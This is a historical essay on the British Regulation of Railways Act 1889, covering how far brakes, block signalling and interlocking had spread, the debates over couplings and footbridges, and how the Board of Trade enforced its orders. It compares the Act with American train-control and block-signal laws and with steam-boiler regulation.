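Continuous brakes had spread unevenly, according to figures that Hicks Beach confirmed on 18 June (Hansard). In England, 18 per cent of the rolling stock had no continuous brake, 22 per cent had one that failed the Board's conditions, and the remaining 60 per cent had a satisfactory one. In Scotland, 40 per cent of vehicles had no continuous brake. The four main Irish lines had only one engine and six vehicles with satisfactory brakes, all belonging to the Great Southern and Western. Railways therefore had ample experience of the brake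 in daily use, but some companies clearly would not fit it soon without a law.

The danger of non-automatic brakes had been plain for at least ten years. Adams argued in 1879 that they were dangerous partly because they nearly always worked, so railwaymen came to trust them. He predicted that companies would keep using them until "some not-to-be forgotten catastrophe of the first magnitude".

### Signals, inspection and cost

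Block working and interlocking had spread further than brakes. By 1887 block working covered about nine-tenths of double track, and interlocking about nine-tenths of points and signals. The Board could follow their progress because the Act of 1873 made the companies fill in a standard form. The form, set out in the schedule to the Irish Statute Book's *Railway Regulation Act (Returns of Signal Arrangements, Working, & C.) 1873*, required each company to give the number of places where a passenger line met another line, a siding or a crossover. The company then had to state how many of these met the inspectors' usual requirements and how many did not, with separate columns for interlocking. An inspector could check the answers by visiting a place and trying the levers, and could check a brake just as easily by parting the pipe and seeing whether the brake blocks went on.

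Block working was harder to inspect because it depended partly on how staff behaved. Channing gave the Commons an example in 1886, recorded in Hansard. The Somerset and Dorset Railway had reported that it worked its single line by absolute block and train staff. After a fatal accident that February, it emerged that an official at Bath had been arranging by telegraph where trains should pass each other. Even the rules of the Railway Clearing House, the companies' joint body, allowed goods trains that were shunting to enter a section that was not clear. Mange found in 1898 that on about 94 per cent of the double track in his survey, nothing mechanical forced signalmen to obey the block instruments, so safety there depended on their keeping to the rules. An inspector who found the right instruments in a signal box could not tell from them whether the signalman obeyed them.

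The poorer companies came closest to failing the condition on cost. At the end of 1890 the Great Northern of Ireland, the company in the Armagh accident, still worked only 14 per cent of its double track and less than 9 per cent of its single track by absolute block. It had satisfactory interlocking at 125 of 473 places. According to Hansard, the Board of Trade authorised it to raise £60,220 of new capital to comply. That is about £111 for each of its 541 miles, though the company may have paid for some of the work in other ways.

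Parliament helped railway companies pay for the work by changing the terms on which they could borrow. The Act allowed a company to raise money for the equipment by issuing debentures, a form of secured loan, that ranked equally with its existing ones or ahead of them. This put some of the risk on the company's existing lenders. The Earl of Morley told the Lords that this was a "very strong" power, and he presumed that only extremely poor and small railways would use it. Whether companies can afford a remedy therefore depends partly on the law that requires it, and a remedy can become more affordable while a Bill is going through Parliament.

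### The coupling clause

British goods wagons were joined by short chains. To couple two wagons, a man usually stepped between them and lifted the chain of one on to the hook of the other. If the wagons moved, the buffers could crush him. People understood this hazard as well as any on the railway, but only some of the possible remedies were proven.

Automatic couplings, which join two wagons when they are pushed together, were not yet a mature technology in Britain in 1889. Railway workers had tested automatic and other safety couplings at Nine Elms, in London, a few years earlier, and had paid for the prizes themselves. Channing said in 1886 that the trials had produced many practical inventions and that one satisfactory coupling reportedly cost £1 a truck. He compared this with the £3 10s. that companies were prepared to spend on electric alarms to reassure first-class passengers. But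 the Nine Elms trial, like the earlier one at Newark, did not prove that the equipment would work in daily use.

American experience was not much help in 1889. Several states had passed laws on safety couplings by 1886, but American goods cars were much longer than British wagons and there were fewer of them to couple. Congress did not require automatic couplings nationally until 1893, and it gave the railroads five years to comply, later adding two more. When C. T. Ritchie, then head of the Board of Trade, proposed a similar law for Britain in February 1899, he too wanted to allow five years, according to Hansard. A quick order for automatic couplings in 1889 would have been hard to justify.

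There was also a much simpler remedy, the coupling pole. This is a long stick with a hook that lets a man lift the chain from beside the wagons, without going between them, if the chain is light enough. On 5 August 1889 Channing proposed an amendment that would in practice have led to poles and light three-link chains everywhere. The Midland Railway already used them, and he believed the North Western did too. He called it the cheapest possible change and said accidents had fallen since the Midland adopted the pole.

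Channing gave no figures for that fall and had campaigned for safer couplings for years, so his claim needs some caution. But Hicks Beach did not dispute it. He said he could not accept the amendment "in view of the pledges I gave" when he introduced the Bill, and promised that the matter would not escape his attention. Channing reminded him that the Board would soon have an official return on couplings, and withdrew the amendment.

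Three days earlier, M'Laren had told the House that "a few interested persons" were responsible, and said these were owners of private wagons more than railway companies. Many goods wagons belonged to collieries and merchants, who would have had to pay for new couplings although the men at risk mostly worked for someone else. M'Laren's explanation is plausible but rests largely on his word. He represented a railway town and named nobody, and Hicks Beach never said in public who had opposed the clauses.

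Hicks Beach's drafting seems to have added to the opposition to his coupling clause. M'Laren and Channing both supported safer couplings but thought the original clause went too far. Channing proposed a standard instead, that men should not need to go between the wagons, and believed a clause of that kind might have met the objections. By then, Hicks Beach had already promised to leave couplings alone.

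Private ownership of wagons also made a coupling law harder to enforce than a brake law. Passenger carriages normally belonged to railway companies, which the Board of Trade already dealt with, but a coal wagon might belong to a merchant who had never sent the Board a return. In 1899 Ritchie proposed forbidding railway companies to haul any truck without an automatic coupling, whoever owned it. Making the companies responsible for the trucks they hauled required no technology that was missing in 1889.

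The wider history suggests why the workers' case was weak in Parliament. *No Good Reason for the Government to Interfere* (Esbester, 2006) found no law specifically about the safety of railway employees between 1825 and 1893. The companies had many allies among MPs, promised voluntary improvements and refused to recognise trade unions. Court decisions also made it very hard for injured workers to claim compensation, so an accident to a shunter cost his employer little. An Act of 1900 gave the Board power to make general rules for the workers' safety. In the year before it passed, 582 railway workers died and more than 15,000 were injured.

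### Level crossings, footbridges and hours

Bridges are a well-proven remedy, and an inspector can easily check whether one has been built. If they were left out of the Act because they weren't ready to be required, the obstacle must have been cost. That is quite possible, since a company might have had to build a separate bridge at every busy crossing, but Hicks Beach gave the House no estimate of the cost and no separate reason for dropping the power to require them.

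Channing tried to restore part of it on 5 August, with an amendment on footbridges and subways at stations where many people had to cross the tracks every day. He said he had one or two notorious cases in mind. Hicks Beach replied that he felt bound by his promise to the Bill's opponents, as he had on couplings. He may also have thought the bridges too expensive.

A limit on working hours is a better example of a remedy that was not ready. The Bill made companies report overtime but did not limit it. One member wanted an eight-hour limit, but Hicks Beach asked what a man should do if an accident happened at the end of his eighth hour, when staying to help would break the law. Channing, who usually spoke for the railway workers, said that most of them opposed a compulsory eight-hour day, so the limit had little chance in any session. MPs friendly to the unions did get a law on hours in 1893,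 which Esbester notes they presented as a passenger safety measure.

### The communication cord of 1868

Parliament had already tried requiring a safety device before there was one that worked well on most lines. In 1864 Franz Müller murdered a fellow passenger in a closed compartment on a London train, where passengers had no reliable way to call for help. The *Regulation of Railways Act, 1868*, as published in the Irish Statute Book, eventually required any passenger train that ran more than 20 miles without stopping to have an "efficient means of communication" between passengers and crew, approved by the Board of Trade. The maximum penalty was £10 for each failure to comply.

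The Board received about 200 inventions. John Bright, then its head, told the Commons in April 1869 (Hansard) that it had approved a rope along the outside of the carriages, just above the windows. A committee of railway managers had recommended it, and the managers were all willing to adopt it. Bright thought the rope was almost as easy to reach as one inside.

H. B. Sheridan, an MP who disagreed, set out the objections that August, according to Hansard. A passenger had to lean out of the window and pull hard enough to take up a great deal of slack, which elderly people could not do, and frost or snow could stop the rope from working. Colonel Yolland, one of the Board's own inspectors, had strongly condemned the rope. Sheridan also reported that the electric system on the South Eastern Railway, one of the companies that had chosen electricity, had failed 3 times in 500 cases and 7 times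 in another 714, or less than 1 per cent of the time.

Tyler reported that the rope's results had "not been satisfactory", in a passage that the telegraph engineer W. E. Langdon quoted in *Intercommunication in Trains* (1877). In June 1872 the Board's head, Chichester Fortescue, told the Commons that the system had "to a great extent, proved a failure" (Hansard). The Board decided to withdraw its approval from 1 January 1873, but postponed this because the companies could not agree on a replacement (Hansard). That July Fortescue said he would withdraw approval absolutely on 1 August, but would accept an American version, with the cord inside the carriage, for the time being (Hansard).

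For more than four years, then, a company could obey the law by fitting a rope that often did not work. Parliament had made this more likely by writing the duty so that the Board could approve or reject what the companies proposed, but could not prescribe a system of its own. Joseph Chamberlain explained this limit in 1881, when he confirmed that the Board had withdrawn its approval, as Hansard records. The companies therefore had little reason to propose anything expensive.

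The South Eastern's results suggest that some lines could have had something much better than the rope in 1869, but the Board chose what the managers wanted over the objections of its own inspector. There was some case for Parliament to wait until the technology was ready. Electric alarms were difficult to use on lines where trains often divided, and carriages from different companies needed the same system to run together. Langdon counted four electrical systems in service in 1873, and only two were still in practical use when he wrote.

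The duty also meant that the Board could correct its mistake by withdrawing approval, without needing another Act. Without any duty, many companies might have fitted nothing. But the duty's narrow scope lasted much longer than the rope did. Channing tried to extend communication to all passenger trains in 1889, in the amendment that also covered footbridges, and Ritchie was still proposing the extension ten years later.

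### What maturity explains

Scored against the four conditions, the cases come out roughly like this. Some of the entries are judgements, especially those on cost.

| Measure | Hazard understood | Works in daily use | Easy to inspect | Cost bearable | Required by law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic brake, 1889 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with borrowing for poor companies | Yes |
| Interlocking, 1889 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with borrowing for poor companies | Yes |
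| Block working, 1889 | Yes | Yes | Only partly | Yes, with borrowing for poor companies | Yes |
| Coupling pole, 1889 | Yes | Yes, on the Midland | Yes | Probably | No |
| Automatic coupling, 1889 | Yes | Not in Britain | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Bridges at level crossings, 1889 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Passenger communication, 1868 | Yes | Only on some lines | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The communication duty shows that Parliament could pass a safety law without a mature remedy, and the coupling pole suggests that maturity alone did not guarantee legislation. Maturity does explain why the Act covered these three devices, probably because it left fewer people with a reason to object. By 1889 most large companies had already paid for most of the equipment, so a law would cost them little more. That was less true in 1884, when the government's Bill did not pass, although engineers already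 knew nearly as much about brakes. According to Hansard, that Bill included a power to require them.

Weak opposition mattered so much because the session was nearly over. The government had ruled out new controversial business, and a single member could delay a Bill by objecting at the right moment. Parliament could still require devices that most companies had accepted, but it had very little chance of passing a measure that even a small group was determined to oppose.

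M'Laren did not accept that time was the obstacle. He said the government could pass the Bill if it chose, because its passage depended on where ministers placed it in the day's business, and he thought a milder coupling clause would meet little resistance. He may have been right, but Hicks Beach had just seen single objections stop the first Bill twice and had good reason not to risk the second. Nobody who spoke on Channing's amendment said that the coupling pole did not work.

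## What the Act bound railway companies to do, and with what result

The 1889 Act did not itself oblige any railway company to install anything. It gave the Board of Trade the power to order companies to adopt interlocking, block working and automatic brakes. The common account that Parliament made all three compulsory in 1889 is roughly right about the outcome. But a company had to interlock its points and signals only after the Board ordered it to, and by the date in the order. For the company in the Armagh accident, that date was almost three years after the collision. Two years after that date, one Scottish company was still refusing to comply with part of its order.

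### The power and its limits

Section 1 of the *Regulation of Railways Act 1889* let the Board order a company to do any of three things:

- adopt the block system on all or any of its lines open to passengers
- interlock the points and signals on or connected with those lines
- provide and use, on all trains carrying passengers, continuous brakes that met five conditions.

Each order had to set a time limit, and the Board could include exceptions. Before making an order, it had to consider the nature and extent of the traffic on the railway and hear any company or person it thought entitled to a hearing. The power mostly did not cover lines that carried only goods.

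The section provided that the Board "may from time to time" make such orders, so a minister who made none would not obviously have broken the law. The passenger communication duty of 1868 had applied to every long-distance train without the need for an order. The newer method was more flexible, because the Board could give a poor line with three trains a day more time to comply than a busy main line, and could change the terms later without asking Parliament. But it made the result depend on how firmly each minister used the power.

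If a company ignored an order, section 2 let the Board apply to the Railway and Canal Commission, a tribunal for railway disputes, which could command the company to obey. The Board could not fine the company itself. The Act did set fines for smaller matters, such as a penalty of up to 40 shillings (£2) for every ticket issued without the fare printed on it after a date fixed by the Board. It set no such fine for running a train without an automatic brake. A command from the Commission was presumably a more serious threat to a large company than a £2 fine, but the Board had to decide to start the case.

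Section 3 set the borrowing terms that had worried Lord Morley. The company sent in an estimate, and the Board decided how much of it was proper capital spending. The company could then borrow that sum at up to 5 per cent interest without anyone else's permission, but only to spend on the work in the order.

Section 4 required companies to report which staff in safety-related jobs worked more than a number of hours set by the Board. From 1893, as Byles explained, the Board could investigate a complaint about long hours and order the company to submit a better schedule, which the Commission could enforce. Rules on brakes and signals had developed in the same order, with companies required to file returns on them in the 1870s and to install them later.

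### Five conditions for brakes and none for signals

The conditions for brakes were performance conditions: rules about what a device must achieve that leave the choice of device to the company.

| The brake must | Practical effect |
|---|---|
| Act instantaneously, and let both the driver and the guards apply it | A guard who saw danger did not have to signal to the driver first |
| Apply itself if the continuity of its action failed | Ruled out the simple vacuum brake used at Armagh |
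| Be capable of acting on every vehicle, with or without passengers | Caused difficulty with goods wagons in passenger trains |
| Be in regular use in daily working | Ruled out a brake kept only for emergencies |
| Be durable and easy to maintain | Left room for judgement |

The second condition was the most exact and dealt directly with what went wrong at Armagh. The others were looser. Brakes had to be instantaneous in action, which no brake literally is, and Parliament did not adopt the Royal Commission's proposal that every train should be able to stop within 500 yards. This looseness probably mattered little in practice, because several brakes already in daily use met all five conditions. In 1910, Byles wrote that the conditions had become "axiomatic in brake practice".

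Parliament set no comparable conditions for block working or interlocking, and the Board did not define either in its orders. Byles presumed that it intended companies to choose how to achieve what the two systems were generally understood to do.

The companies used this freedom, and Mange found in 1898 that practically every one had its own kind of block apparatus. A safer version than the usual bells and indicators had an electric lock that held the signal at danger until the signalman at the next box released it. Companies had fitted such locks on only about 1,200 kilometres of double track, and only two companies, the Metropolitan District and the London, Chatham and Dover, had them throughout. Even the three large companies running between London and Scotland mostly relied on apparatus without locks.

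Mange thought the unlocked block system gave less protection against human error than French practice did, but British managers trusted it enough to send trains out two or three minutes apart near the large stations. Because the unlocked version was still a block system, a company could use it to satisfy the order for block working, and the Board would presumably have struggled to demand locks under the Act.

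On single-track lines the Board was much stricter. It authorised only three methods of working, supplied draft rules for the staff and ticket system, and required companies to submit electrical apparatus for approval. Byles thought it "somewhat curious" that the Board was so exact here when it left block working undefined on double track, which made up most of the network.

### Who should choose the equipment

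Some MPs feared that the government would end up choosing the railways' equipment. John Brunner, the member for Northwich, told the Commons on 2 August 1889 that it would be "a very serious thing" if the government decided which form of carriage, coupling or brake was the proper one. Hansard records him arguing that passengers and staff would be safer in the long run if these choices were left to "those who understand them best". He was happy for Parliament and the press to put pressure on railway managers, and he was glad that Hicks Beach had dropped a clause requiring carriages to be of a form the Board of Trade approved.

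Brunner was replying to Bernard Molloy, an Irish member with nearly the opposite worry. Molloy thought the clause on brakes covered only special kinds, and wanted the Board to be able to make rules that would cover future inventions. Hicks Beach had described a more modest purpose for the power, which was to let the Board enforce on "recalcitrant railway companies" what experience had already shown to be necessary.

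The government gave Brunner its clearest answer three weeks later, when Lord Balfour assured the Lords that the Board would not prescribe any brake by name (Hansard).

The communication cord of 1868 gives Brunner's argument some support, because the Board approved it after its own inspector had condemned it. But a committee of railway managers had recommended the cord, so the people who were supposed to understand the matter best had also chosen badly. Brunner's objection was also much stronger against the carriage clause, which was abandoned, than against performance conditions, which let companies choose among brakes and inventors develop better ones.

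Molloy got part of what he wanted. A brake invented in 1895 could qualify if it met the conditions, but the Board could not use the Act to order an entirely new kind of safety device. As a result, Byles wrote in 1910, the Board still could not require any equipment or method that no statute covered when it investigated an accident. It could also insist on appliances for new lines that it had no power to order for old ones, so the gap between them, which the Act had been meant to close, could open again as the technology improved.

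Parliament later gave the Board broader powers. The 1900 Act on railway workers' safety let it make rules on twelve listed subjects and on similar unlisted ones. In return, the companies could appeal to the Railway and Canal Commission. By 1910 they had appealed against one proposed rule and won.

### The Great Northern of Ireland's order

In August 1890, a year after the Act, the Board had still not issued the Great Northern of Ireland an order on its brakes. Hicks Beach told the Commons, according to Hansard, that the company had promised to fit brakes that met the conditions and that an order would follow shortly. The Board issued the order on 20 November 1890, 526 days after the accident. It gave the company 18 months, until 20 May 1892, to complete all three measures.

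The company had a great deal left to do. Figures for the end of 1890, which Hicks Beach confirmed as substantially correct in a reply preserved in Hansard, show how much:

| Requirement | Places or sidings where the company met it | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interlocking of levers | 125 | 473 | 26% |
| Bringing levers together at one point | 116 | 473 | 25% |
| Safety points on goods lines and sidings | 62 | 333 | 19% |

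One company had 348 places left to interlock in under 17 months, or about 21 a month. It also had to extend block working over most of its 541 miles and fit automatic brakes.

At the maximum rate of 5 per cent, interest on the full £60,220 that the Board allowed the company to raise would have cost £3,011 a year, or less than £6 a mile. That was a real expense for a railway with many quiet branches, but probably not a ruinous one.

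In June 1891 an Irish member, Knox, asked whether the Board would go to the Commission at once if the company missed its deadline. Hicks Beach said it would be his duty to see that the order was carried out, but he would not promise any particular action without knowing the circumstances. The company had told him that it would do all it could.

It is uncertain whether the Great Northern finished the work by 20 May 1892. The best evidence is indirect. In August 1893 Mundella, by then back at the Board of Trade, told the Commons that there had been "general compliance" with the order on brakes and mixed trains everywhere except on the Highland Railway. His statement, recorded in Hansard, suggests that the Great Northern had done most of the work on its brakes by then. It does not show whether the company met the deadline or how much of the interlocking it had completed.

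### Mixed trains

The long wait for orders was largely due to mixed trains, which carried passengers and goods together. Most goods wagons had no brake pipe, so if they ran between the engine and the carriages, the driver's continuous brake could not work on the carriages. The third condition required a brake that could act on every vehicle, but many country lines had too little traffic to fill separate passenger and goods trains.

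Hicks Beach asked his inspectors to work out acceptable limits with a committee of the companies' general managers. In August 1890 he admitted he had postponed the orders for many of the principal companies during these discussions. He also said the Act was already having an effect, because most companies were preparing to comply without waiting for their orders.

The compromise let companies run a limited number of mixed trains if they put the carriages in front, next to the engine, where the brake could work. The goods wagons behind did not need the brake. This considerably relaxed the third condition, but it protected the people on the train better than the old arrangement.

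The Highland Railway, in the north of Scotland, would not accept the Board's order on mixed trains. The Board made the order on 16 February 1891 and allowed two and a half years to comply. On 17 August 1893, the day after the deadline, a Scottish member asked Mundella to withdraw or modify it, saying that mixed trains made up nearly half the service on the Highland and other Scottish railways and that railway officials considered the new arrangement impracticable. Mundella replied that the arrangement was already normal on a large proportion of lines, and that the company had "done nothing" despite two and a half years' notice.

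The company's case had some substance. In the exchange recorded in Hansard as *Mixed Trains on the Highland Railway*, its supporters argued that it served a sparsely populated area, that rearranging its trains would mean building expensive loop sidings, and that it had run mixed trains safely for nearly 40 years. Mundella thought they exaggerated the cost, and he pointed to several accidents on the Highland that better brakes would have helped to prevent. He said the line's steep gradients and sharp curves made the brake especially necessary. One of the company's trains had been in a collision near Auchnashellach in 1892. In a report that Hicks Beach quoted in Hansard, the inspector described a repeat as "well-nigh impossible" once the order was in force.

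Mundella nevertheless extended the deadline to 31 December 1893 at the company's request, and said he intended to take the steps in the Act if it missed the new date (Hansard). The company missed it, and in August 1894 Mundella's successor, James Bryce, said it had made "no effort" to put its carriages in front, even though the Board had made concessions on the number of mixed trains. Bryce still hoped that such an "important and wealthy Corporation" would comply without legal proceedings (Hansard).

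By March 1901 the Board believed the dispute was over. Gerald Balfour, who then headed it, told the Commons that, according to the company, all the engines and passenger vehicles in the Highland's mixed trains had automatic brakes. When an MP named Weir disputed this from his own experience of the line, Balfour asked him to put it in writing (Hansard, 1901). Part of the disagreement was about what the rules required. Weir had seen wagons without continuous brakes in these trains, and Balfour explained a few days later that the Board did not forbid them (Hansard). A later minister told the House that companies could still run mixed trains in 1912, with a limit of 25 vehicles (Hansard, 1912).

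The Highland Railway complied at some point between five and twelve years after the Act, and only with concessions. The case shows how much the Board relied on persuasion even when it had legal power. Byles thought the Board's control of railway working still depended "quite as much" on the companies' goodwill as on legislation.

### The Festiniog and other exceptions

The Festiniog, a narrow-gauge slate railway in north Wales, had a better claim to special treatment. It ran six or seven goods wagons in front of four or five carriages, with 70 to 85 slate wagons behind. Colonel Rich, one of the Board's inspectors, wanted to end this practice and to make the company fit brakes and adopt block working. But he accepted that the wagons that went into the quarries could not have brake pipes, because the wagons sat so low that loose slates and the rollers on the track would break the pipes. He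 proposed measuring these trains by counting four goods wagons or five quarrymen's carriages as one vehicle and a large engine as three.

According to *Day Log/1890-11-14* in Festipedia, an encyclopedia run by the railway's heritage group, the Board amended its draft order to give some exemption and made the final order on 18 December 1890. The company estimated that compliance would cost about £2,000.

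| Company | Date of order | Time allowed | Deadline | Time since Armagh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Northern of Ireland | 20 November 1890 | 18 months | May 1892 | 2 years 11 months |
| Festiniog, block working | 18 December 1890 | 1 year | December 1891 | 2 years 6 months |
| Festiniog, interlocking and brakes | 18 December 1890 | 2 years | December 1892 | 3 years 6 months |
| Highland | 16 February 1891 | 2½ years, later extended | December 1893 | 4 years 6 months |

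The Board made other exceptions. Byles mentioned certificates that excused a company from block working on stretches where it could not keep trains strictly apart. The Board also accepted simpler locking for some sidings and let companies attach a certain proportion of vehicles without brakes to passenger trains.

An Act of 1896 added another exception for light railways, which were cheaply built lines with limits on speed and vehicle weight. The Board could let them do without some signals, and staff could work the points by levers on the ground instead of from a signal box. An existing branch line could also apply to become a light railway, but Byles thought it would gain little, because it already had the expensive equipment.

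That remark is also good evidence of how far companies had complied by 1910, since Byles treated every passenger line in the country as fully equipped. Twelve years earlier, Mange had found all the double track on the block system, although his detailed survey covered the large companies of England and Scotland and none in Ireland. The change was therefore largely complete within ten years of the Act and practically universal within twenty.

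### Deaths before and after

Passengers became safer, but the yearly figures show no clear break in 1889. The 1886 figure below is the one MPs used in 1888. Those for 1887, 1890 and 1894 come from summaries of the official returns in *Shocking Rail Safety Report* (2024), the local history site Rushden Hearts and Soles, and Papers Past's *Railway Accidents in 1894*. The last three figures come from a newspaper item in Utah Digital Newspapers.

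| Year | Passengers killed in train accidents | Remarks |
|---|---|---|
| 1886 | 8 | |
| 1887 | 25 | The same number as died at Hexthorpe |
| 1889 | About 80 or more | Armagh alone killed about 80 |
| 1890 | 18 | The Board was still issuing its main orders |
| 1894 | 16 at most | Another 6 of the dead were railway staff |
| 1901 | 0 | |
| 1908 | 0 | |
| 1925 | 1 | Great Britain only |

One passenger died for every 90.5 million journeys in 1886 and one for every 45.4 million in 1890. The rate probably rose because one or two bad collisions decide the total for any single year, not because the railways had become more dangerous.

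The later years are more impressive. Passengers made about 1,500 million journeys a year in the early 1900s. At the 1890 death rate, about 33 passengers would have died each year, but none died in 1901 or 1908. The newspaper picked those years because they were records, so they exaggerate how safe the railways had become in an ordinary year.

Collisions are a closer test, since block working and brakes were meant to prevent them or make them less severe. According to figures the government gave Parliament, collisions involving passenger trains in the United Kingdom killed 12 passengers and injured 970 in 1875, and killed 2 and injured 456 in 1912 (Hansard, 1913). Injuries more than halved although the railways had become much busier. But the comparison starts 14 years before the Act, and companies installed most of their block working and interlocking in those years, so it cannot separate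 the effects of voluntary and ordered work.

The historian Jack Simmons wrote in *The Oxford Companion to British Railway History* (1999) that the companies carried out the Act "with an ill grace and some shuffling", and that serious accidents caused by inadequate braking then ceased in Britain. He considered the Act the most striking case of direct state intervention in the working of the railways in the nineteenth century, and "entirely beneficent".

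Simmons's claim about brakes is more persuasive than the totals, because it concerns the kind of accident that automatic brakes prevent. It is also consistent with what Mundella said in August 1893, before full compliance, that the worst recent accident, in County Antrim, had happened to a mixed train whose carriages lacked proper brake power. But if braking accidents stopped once the brakes were fitted, that mainly shows that the brakes worked, and companies might have fitted them without the Act.

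A rough calculation suggests that most companies would have made these changes by about the same time without the Act. Between 1880 and 1887 the share of carriages with satisfactory brakes rose from 7 to 59 per cent, or by about 7.4 percentage points a year. At that pace the remaining 41 per cent would have taken five and a half years, until about 1893. Engines were being fitted more slowly and would have taken until about 1895. The same method gives about 1890 for both interlocking and block working on double track. These dates are close to the deadlines in the Board of Trade's orders, and the dates for interlocking and block working are earlier than the deadlines.

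The calculation is too optimistic about when the last companies would have finished, though, because it assumes the slowest would have kept up with the average. The Great Northern of Ireland extended block working to only 16 more miles in 1890, and at the end of that year at least 465 of its 541 miles were still without it. At that rate it would have finished around 1920, whereas the Board's order gave it until May 1892.

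## Accidents and safety laws in other industries and countries

Parliament passed the 1889 Act in eleven weeks, and most companies could comply within a few years because they already had much of the equipment. This fits the idea that a mature remedy, one that is ready to be required, leads to a fast and workable law. But one Act is weak evidence, and cases that could refute the idea are more useful. American railroads provide two such cases, an immature remedy that became law just as fast and a mature one that waited decades.

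### Positive train control

On 12 September 2008 a commuter train in Chatsworth, a district of Los Angeles, passed a red signal and ran head-on into a freight train. The collision killed 25 people and injured more than 100. Investigators believed the commuter train's driver had missed the signal while texting. The Rail Safety Improvement Act became law on 16 October, 34 days after the collision, less than half the time the British Act took after Armagh.

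The Act required positive train control by the end of 2015 on main lines that carried passengers or certain poisonous cargoes. The term covers any system that automatically prevents collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, trains entering track where people are working, and trains running through points left in the wrong position. In the version most railroads chose, a computer on the locomotive finds the train's position by satellite and receives speed limits and signal settings by radio. If the engineer does not slow down in time, the computer gives a warning and then applies the brakes.

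The Chatsworth accident, like Armagh, sped up a change that people already wanted. The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2018) explains that federal accident investigators had asked the regulator to study automatic train control in 1970, after a collision at Darien, Connecticut. A Bill that would have required it in some circumstances had been before Congress since 2007, partly because of a 2005 accident in which chlorine gas killed nine people.

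The equipment was much less ready than automatic brakes had been in 1889. *Positive Train Control* (2015), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, lists more than 20 major components, including radios, locomotive computers, trackside units and office servers. Some had existed in some form before 2008, but nobody had designed or tested any of them for this purpose, or to work with so many others. Amtrak, the national passenger company, had used a simpler form of automatic control on its own north-eastern tracks since 1991. Other railroads had developed radio-based systems from 1983, but these worked only on lines with signals and looked too expensive to install nationwide.

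Cost was also a serious objection. In 2009 the Federal Railroad Administration, the safety regulator, estimated that the equipment would cost more than $10 billion to install and $850 million a year to maintain, but would prevent only $90 million a year in accident costs. By 2018 its estimate for installation was about $14 billion, nearly as much as American railroads invest in a typical year. The benefit was small because collisions and derailments kill few people. In the ten years to February 2016, 7,695 people died in accidents on American railroads. About 95 per cent were trespassers or died at level crossings, and only 75 were passengers.

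In September 2015, a few months before the deadline, 20 of the 29 railroads that GAO interviewed expected to finish one to five years late. Three more could not give a date. The office server for the large freight railroads' system was still in final testing, and only two or three suppliers made each of the main components. One small railroad had found thousands of defects when it tested its system. Because trains often run on other railroads' tracks, one large freight railroad had to decide with each of 260 others whether they needed the equipment.

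The regulator was struggling too. Railroads had to submit safety plans for approval, and a plan could run to more than 5,000 pages. The regulator had 13 technical staff to support the whole programme, and it took about seven months to review the first plan.

The Board of Trade could set a separate deadline for each British company, but the American deadline was in the Act itself, so only Congress could move it. Railroads' customers feared that trains would stop running if Congress did not extend the deadline. ASIS International's *A Deadline Derailment* (2016) quotes a chemical industry study that predicted plant shutdowns, lost jobs and harm to public health. On 29 October 2015, nine weeks before the deadline, Congress moved it to the end of 2018 and allowed up to two more years for any railroad that had installed all its hardware and met other conditions. According to the U.S. Department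 of Transportation's *Background*, the regulator had to approve the extra time for any railroad that qualified.

By mid-2018, the system was operating on 66 per cent of the freight route miles that needed it, but on only 2 per cent of the passenger network. The Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced on 29 December 2020 that the system was working on all 57,536 required miles. That was two days before the final deadline, but five years after the original one and twelve years after the Act.

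Immature technology was probably the main cause of the delay. Five railroads expected to have their own tracks ready by the end of 2015, and four of them had not chosen the large freight companies' new system. The comparison is useful because all five were under the same law, but their networks were small. At least one was too optimistic, as Caltrain, a commuter line near San Francisco, had installed less than 90 per cent of its hardware by June 2018.

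Some of the delay may have been due to reluctance. The Congressional Research Service notes that the line at Chatsworth lacked automatic stopping equipment, though such equipment had existed for decades. The cost of fitting it to freight locomotives as well seems to have been part of the reason.

This doesn't show that Congress should have waited for the technology to mature. The regulator had been hoping for cheaper equipment since at least 1998, but without a mandate few railroads had much reason to buy it, and few suppliers had much reason to develop it. Delay was also dangerous. Fatal accidents happened in Washington State in December 2017 and in South Carolina in February 2018, on lines where the equipment was only partly installed.

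### American block signals

A century earlier, Congress did not require the block system, although it was a far more mature remedy. In June 1906 Congress asked the Interstate Commerce Commission, then the federal railroad regulator, to investigate block signals and automatic train control (Interstate Commerce Commission, 1907). On 30 December, before the Commission had finished, a collision at Terra Cotta station in Washington, D.C., killed 43 people. The Commission reported eight weeks later and recommended that Congress make the block system compulsory on passenger lines generally within three or four years. It had reached similar conclusions in 1903, 1904 and 1905.

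The block system was clearly ready. Fifty of the principal railroads used it, and it covered 48,743 miles. The simplest version cost about $30 a mile for a telegraph wire and $75 or less for a signal at each station. Extra telegraph operators could cost much more, but one railroad that relied mostly on existing staff increased its operators' wage bill by less than 5 per cent. In the two years to July 1906, only 20 of the 160 most prominent collisions happened on lines that the Commission listed as having telegraph or automatic block signals, even though railroads used these signals mainly on their busiest lines.

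The Commission thought the only argument against compulsion was that many railroads were making fair progress without it. Hicks Beach had said much the same about British companies in 1888.

The Commission was more cautious about automatic stops, which apply the brakes if a train passes a signal at danger. City railways in New York and Boston used them successfully, but those lines were less exposed to snow and frost than ordinary railroads. The Commission wanted the government to test the stops before Congress considered a law. A federal board took up this work, and its results appear in The Signal Engineer's *First Annual Report of the Block Signal and Train Control Board* (1909). By then the board had reported on 184 inventions of various kinds and found only 12 worth trying on a railroad. It had also endorsed the recommendation on block signals.

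The United States did not require block signals nationally until 1947, according to the Congressional Research Service. The requirement covered lines where freight trains ran at 50 miles an hour or more, or passenger trains at 60 or more. In 1920, Congress had let the Interstate Commerce Commission order automatic stops, which were a less mature technology than block signals, and in 1922 the Commission ordered them or similar equipment on about 5,000 miles of track. In 2008, about 40 per cent of the North American network still had no signals.

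This is strong evidence that legislation can be slow even when a mature remedy exists. The Terra Cotta collision was a weak argument for requiring block signals, because the line already had them and the Commission blamed lax operation. But most of the other prominent collisions of those years made a better case, because they happened on lines without block signals.

### British steam boilers

Boiler explosions killed 390 people in Britain between 1863 and 1868, while 244 railway passengers died in the same period. In *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, Bartrip asks why the government did so little about the explosions. Recorded deaths from them rose from 209 in the 1840s to 710 in the 1860s. The main causes, bad construction and misuse, were known. Some workers put bricks on safety valves to raise the pressure.

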